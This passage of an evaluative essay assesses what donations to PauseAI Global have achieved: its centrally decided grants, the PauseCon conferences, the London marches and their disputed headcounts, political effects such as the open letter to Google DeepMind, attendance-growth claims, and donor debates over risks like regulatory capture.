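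There are good reasons to decide grants centrally. Dividing €40,000 equally among fifteen countries would give each about €2,700, which is too little to employ anyone and perhaps more than some new groups could use well. Central decisions let PauseAI Global give more to places where it expects a protest or a meeting with politicians to have more influence. They also make it clear who is responsible if a grant goes badly.

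The people who decide on grants may know very little about the city where an event will take place. Their preference for volunteers with a record of contributions could disadvantage regions where PauseAI is weak. PauseAI wants to expand in Asia, for example, where few people have had the chance to build such a record. The published rules give rejected applicants no way to appeal. Organisers who hope for another grant have a reason not to criticise the executive team, even when they think its strategy is wrong.

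Chapters decide nearly everything else about their work, so it is a little strange that they have no final say over a €300 grant to one of their own local groups. PauseAI Global could give each established chapter a few thousand euros a year to distribute and ask for a single report on how it used the money. The CEO would then not have to review small requests, and people with local knowledge could answer them faster. But PauseAI Global would find it harder to move money between countries, and chapter directors might favour their friends.

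## What has the money achieved?

Donations to PauseAI Global have helped pay for conferences, protests and campaigns, some of which drew attention from national newspapers and legislators. But no government has agreed to a pause, and the few smaller political changes that followed PauseAI's work have other possible causes.

### Conferences and campaigns

PauseAI says more than 50 people came to the first PauseCon, in London in June 2025. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, puts the number at about 60. The second, in Brussels in February 2026, drew about 80 people from 15 countries. PauseAI UK ran both events on behalf of PauseAI Global, but Miller says Didier Coeurnelle, a volunteer inspired by the London event, initiated and funded the one in Brussels. It isn't public whether Coeurnelle paid the whole bill or whether the money passed through the Dutch foundation.

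PauseAI says that within weeks of the Brussels conference, participants had founded PauseAI Belgium, launched the year's largest AI safety events in Czechia and started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for negligence over AI risk. The German chapter also gained another full-time organiser. One software developer wrote that they quit their job to volunteer full-time after attending the conference. These are good results for a weekend of training, though some participants would probably have started something anyway, since people who travel to Brussels to learn how to organise are already unusually committed.

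PauseAI's first federation-wide campaign was about the AI summit in India in early 2026. Twelve chapters took part, and supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries and added thousands of signatures to a petition. They used Activoice, which lets someone send a personalised email to a politician in under a minute. PauseAI Global introduced the tool but hasn't published what the tool or the campaign cost.

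"Thousands" is vague, and even 5,000 emails would average only about 360 per country. A one-minute email shows less commitment than a letter or a visit. PauseAI argues, perhaps rightly, that politicians judge mass messages by volume and engagement rather than prose, but it has not said how many representatives replied or acted as a result.

A later campaign used fears about jobs to introduce people to the larger risks of AI. In France it included three simultaneous demonstrations, more than 1,000 emails by PauseAI's estimate, and a survey that *Le Monde* reported. The French chapter has its own income, so PauseAI Global's donors deserve only part of the credit.

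### The London march

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a new group focused on the present harms of AI, led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI Global was still funding PauseAI UK at the time, but it is not known how the organisers divided the cost.

Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, an independent report, gave a peak crowd of about 300 and cited Pull the Plug's estimate of 500 for the whole day. PauseAI (2026) claimed "more than 300" in its press release. In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, the sceptical columnist Evans (2026) counted 100 people at the opening rally. These figures could all be true because people came and went. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer's account, wrongly put attendance in the "thousands".

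The march drew three hundred people, a small crowd for London, but it got a lot of publicity for an organisation of PauseAI's size. *MIT Technology Review*, *The Independent* and *The Wall Street Journal*, among others, covered it. PauseAI says several papers also used pictures of its placards to illustrate articles about public concern over AI.

It is less clear that the publicity promoted a pause. Transformer's reporter heard a lot about data centres, water use and the theft of artists' work. One attendee thought the march was mostly about how bad billionaire tech bosses are, and expected to regret going if journalists covered it that way (*thoughts on the pause ai protest*).

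PauseAI later wrote that people who had come because of present harms converged on the demand for a pause "of their own accord" at the closing assembly. An attendee disputed this, writing that each table only listed its worries, that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organisers had agreed on the demand before the march. This disagreement is a reason for some caution about PauseAI's description of how it persuades people, even where its headcounts are accurate.

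PauseAI has also drawn attention outside its protests. A commenter from CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, credited it with good contributions to the debate on French YouTube and with publicly challenging Luc Julia, a prominent sceptic of AI risk, in a way that an organisation like CeSIA would have found difficult. CeSIA is an ally of PauseAI, but it knows the French debate well.

### Has anything changed in politics?

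The strongest candidate for an achievement is PauseAI UK's open letter of August 2025, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking its public commitments on AI safety. Sixty-three politicians from more than ten parties eventually signed it. *Time*, which broke the story, established that the company had not given the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

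The letter may have helped, but Google could also have been responding to the press or the institute, or it may have planned to give access all along. PauseAI Global, which was funding the chapter, announced the FLI grant after the letter came out, so earlier donors probably paid for most of this work.

Several signatories spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK helped organise in December 2025. Miller believes three MPs used the chapter's notes in their speeches. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled one of the chapter's proposed amendments to a cybersecurity bill. Tabling an amendment puts it before Parliament but doesn't make it law.

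PauseAI UK listed a documentary screening in Parliament among its achievements. When a commenter asked about attendance, Miller said two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staffers came.

The conference at the European Parliament, on the last day of PauseCon Brussels, was more substantial. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gave the main speech, and eight of the Parliament's 720 members (MEPs) attended. PauseAI and Miller describe the result differently, but neither reports a change in the rules. PauseAI says the event led Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, to suggest extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional limits on development. Miller says only that Benifei argued the code could cover AI that companies use internally.

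Another MEP, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. PauseAI often cites this as evidence that politicians need a movement behind them. Her request could equally have been a polite way to avoid making a commitment.

The February march is easier to judge because it had a specific aim. On its event page, PauseAI demanded that the head of every AI company publicly support a pause if all competitors paused too, under independent monitoring. PauseAI counted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as having already done so, but not the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has since said publicly that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. This is close to what the marchers wanted, but there is no evidence that they caused it.

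A House of Commons Library report from October 2026 found that the UK still had no law specifically regulating AI, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*.

In September 2025, PauseAI told readers that its American volunteers and others had lobbied against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate then rejected by 99 votes to 1. The vote doesn't count as an achievement of PauseAI Global's money, because PauseAI US organises volunteers there with its own funds. With such a wide margin, the result also can't have depended on any one small group.

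### Does attendance double every seven months?

Miller wrote in the first half of 2026 that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had been doubling about every seven months. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that Miller and a fellow campaigner were the only people at the first one. The November figure in the table comes from CiudadCCS, and *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives the same number. Neither explains who did the count.

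| PauseAI UK protest | People |
|---|---|
| First protest, 2023 | 2 |
| Largest protest by about spring 2025 | Under 50 |
| Summer 2025 | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026, with Pull the Plug | About 300 at the peak |
| 21 November 2026 | About 1,000 |

The protests have clearly grown, but how fast is much less certain, partly because the February 2026 march was a joint event. Miller said that the two main groups each brought about half of the crowd, though many people came for both. A protest in February 2025 was also unusually small, which Miller put down to a lack of time to organise it.

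Growth from 300 people in February to 1,000 in November means a doubling about every five months. But the February figure is uncertain, and the estimated growth rate varies almost threefold depending on which figure is used. The doubling time is almost nine months if the true figure was Pull the Plug's 500, and a little over three months if only PauseAI's half of the 300 should count.

Miller made the claim before the November march, and it held up well. Turnout was higher than the 710 or so people that a seven-month doubling time would have predicted. But this is one successful forecast over nine months. Miller has also described a future in which a million people march in Westminster, which would take another ten doublings. Marches would reach that size in early 2031 if they doubled every five months, in late 2032 if every seven, and in 2034 if every nine. It isn't possible to tell from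 the existing figures which rate is right, or whether growth will slow once the most worried people have joined.

Miller doesn't rely on the trend alone, and told a commenter that nobody should take the specific figure of seven months seriously. In Miller's scenario, the million-person march would follow an AI disaster that shocked the public. The commenter put the chance of the whole scenario at about 0.5%, by multiplying a 50% chance of continued growth by a 10% chance of such a disaster and a 10% chance that the government would respond. Miller put the chance of a disaster at 30% and objected that the last two probabilities are not independent, because the government would be much more likely to act after a disaster. That objection is correct, but the estimate still depends on guesses.

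### News, money and organisers

Bad news about AI may explain recent growth better than donations do. In September 2026, Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, after stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of human extinction. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) also linked that month's protest outside Downing Street to a warning from an Anthropic researcher. Miller said everything had "completely changed" in a week, which suggests the growth was sudden rather than gradual.

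The timing of the funding supports the same conclusion. The British chapter held its largest march almost five months after its funding from PauseAI Global was due to end. PauseAI would answer that years of paid work had given it the name, volunteers and mailing list it needed to make use of the news when it came. The evidence fits both explanations.

Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug brought hundreds of people to Downing Street on 5 December, according to Mills. PauseAI UK's march two weeks earlier, in the same city and after the same alarming news, drew more people. PauseAI UK's organising probably made some difference, but the two marches also had different demands, and some people may not have wanted to protest twice in a fortnight.

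Miller says turnout always correlates strongly with the work put into organising. If so, paying an organiser should produce bigger protests. Money for publicity may do less. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an account of an American march that PauseAI did not run, reports that virtually everyone came because they knew someone else who was going, despite all the flyering. A salary or stipend gives an organiser time to build those relationships.

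PauseAI acknowledged in mid-2026 that its most visible results from early that year were largely planned before its reorganisation. It said that chapters delivered them, while the new organisation staffed, funded and connected them. The London march and the Brussels conference are therefore weak evidence of how well the current executive team spends money. PauseAI also said it could not yet trace the effect of its new systems. It had no way to track participation before its first Activoice campaign, so it has no earlier figures to compare with the new ones.

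Microgrants are even harder to assess. PauseAI requires a report on every completed project, but a web search in December 2026 found none published. Outsiders cannot measure the programme's effect without these reports, or at least a list of projects. Even a full set of reports would mostly show that people had spent the money as promised. To learn whether the grants made a difference, PauseAI would also need to know which projects would have gone ahead without a grant, perhaps by following up with rejected applicants.

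Comparing countries doesn't easily show what the money achieved either. London has had larger AI protests than any other city since 2023. Miller considers this some evidence of the chapter's influence, but admits there are "a million confounders". London also has Google DeepMind's headquarters and hundreds of AI safety researchers.

### Should donors fund it anyway?

Michael Dickens, who compared 28 organisations before choosing where to donate in late 2024, made a case for donating that does not depend on proof of past results. Dickens argued that almost none of the money spent on AI went to safety, and almost none of the safety money went to public advocacy. Polls suggested that many people already supported a pause, so a small group might achieve a lot by organising them. Dickens distrusted research on whether protests work but found the evidence stronger than expected.

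Dickens gave $5,000 to PauseAI Global and planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US, mainly because most leading AI companies are American. Dickens researched each organisation for an hour or two before deciding. Public advocacy is somewhat less neglected now, because PauseAI Global has since received the FLI grant and other groups are organising their own marches. The case for funding PauseAI Global in 2026 therefore depends more on whether it does this work better than those groups do.

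PauseAI argues that experts can already explain the risks to politicians, but that politicians have little reason to act until enough voters care. Those voters could also support safety policies other than a pause, so donations could achieve something even without a treaty. But this makes failure harder to recognise, because PauseAI can count almost any growth in membership as progress.

A commenter on PauseAI's mid-2026 appeal passed on the worry that more skilled political actors would take over any public pressure the movement created. AI companies could set up a sham self-regulatory body, win an exemption for their own "safety research" and use the new rules to shut out competitors. The commenter compared this to the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American regulator created to restrain the railways, which the railways arguably came to use against competition.

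PauseAI replied that it relies on a clear demand, trained leaders and a politically neutral stance to prevent this. A director of PauseAI Australia gave the example of a volunteer who proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI. Within minutes, a representative of another chapter with experience in climate campaigning warned that companies could exploit the guidelines, as they had with greenwashing. Another commenter argued that even captured regulation might be better than an unregulated race. The person who raised the worry disagreed, since capture could entrench the most dangerous companies, but still supported campaigning for a stop.

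A gradual loss of focus seems more likely in the near term than a corporate takeover. A volunteer in Australia estimated that about half of the people who join there care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. The Australian chapter tries to bring every meeting with politicians back to extinction. PauseAI Global can't control why people turn up to a march, though it can revoke a chapter's licence.

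Others fear the movement could do harm even if it stays on message. A commenter on Dickens's analysis argued that the outcome might depend on how much effort AI companies put into safety research at a critical moment, and that executives might put in less if they associated safety with activists they hated. The commenter favoured the kinds of activism that achieve the most for the goodwill they lose, and thought a pause campaign might work better later, when the danger was more obvious.

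Dickens had already argued that cooperation with companies has a poor record, citing OpenAI's failure to give its safety team the computing power it had promised. On timing, PauseAI answers that nobody can build a movement overnight during a crisis. The surge of September 2026 supports this, since the chapter could respond within days because it already existed. The commenter from CeSIA added that a public movement on AI was coming anyway, and preferred one that focused on catastrophic risks. These points suggest that closing PauseAI would not preserve companies' goodwill, though they don't show that the goodwill is unimportant.

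The last dispute is over whether donors can judge PauseAI Global separately from PauseAI US. One critic said they could not, and objected to what the critic considered unwarranted personal attacks on other people in AI safety by Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US. Another commenter read the same posts and thought such confrontation was probably useful on balance. A third pointed out that each organisation's actions will affect the other's reputation as long as they share a name. Even Dickens, who supports both, applied most of the same comments to each.

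PauseAI Global replied that the two organisations had separate leaders and approaches, and promised to explain their shared history later. Its break with the American leadership in September made its position clearer. Their finances are separate, so the Future of Life Institute's grant to PauseAI US paid for nothing in London or Brussels. But a politician who receives an email from "PauseAI" may not know which organisation sent it, and donors to PauseAI Global are still paying to promote a name that the organisation doesn't fully control.
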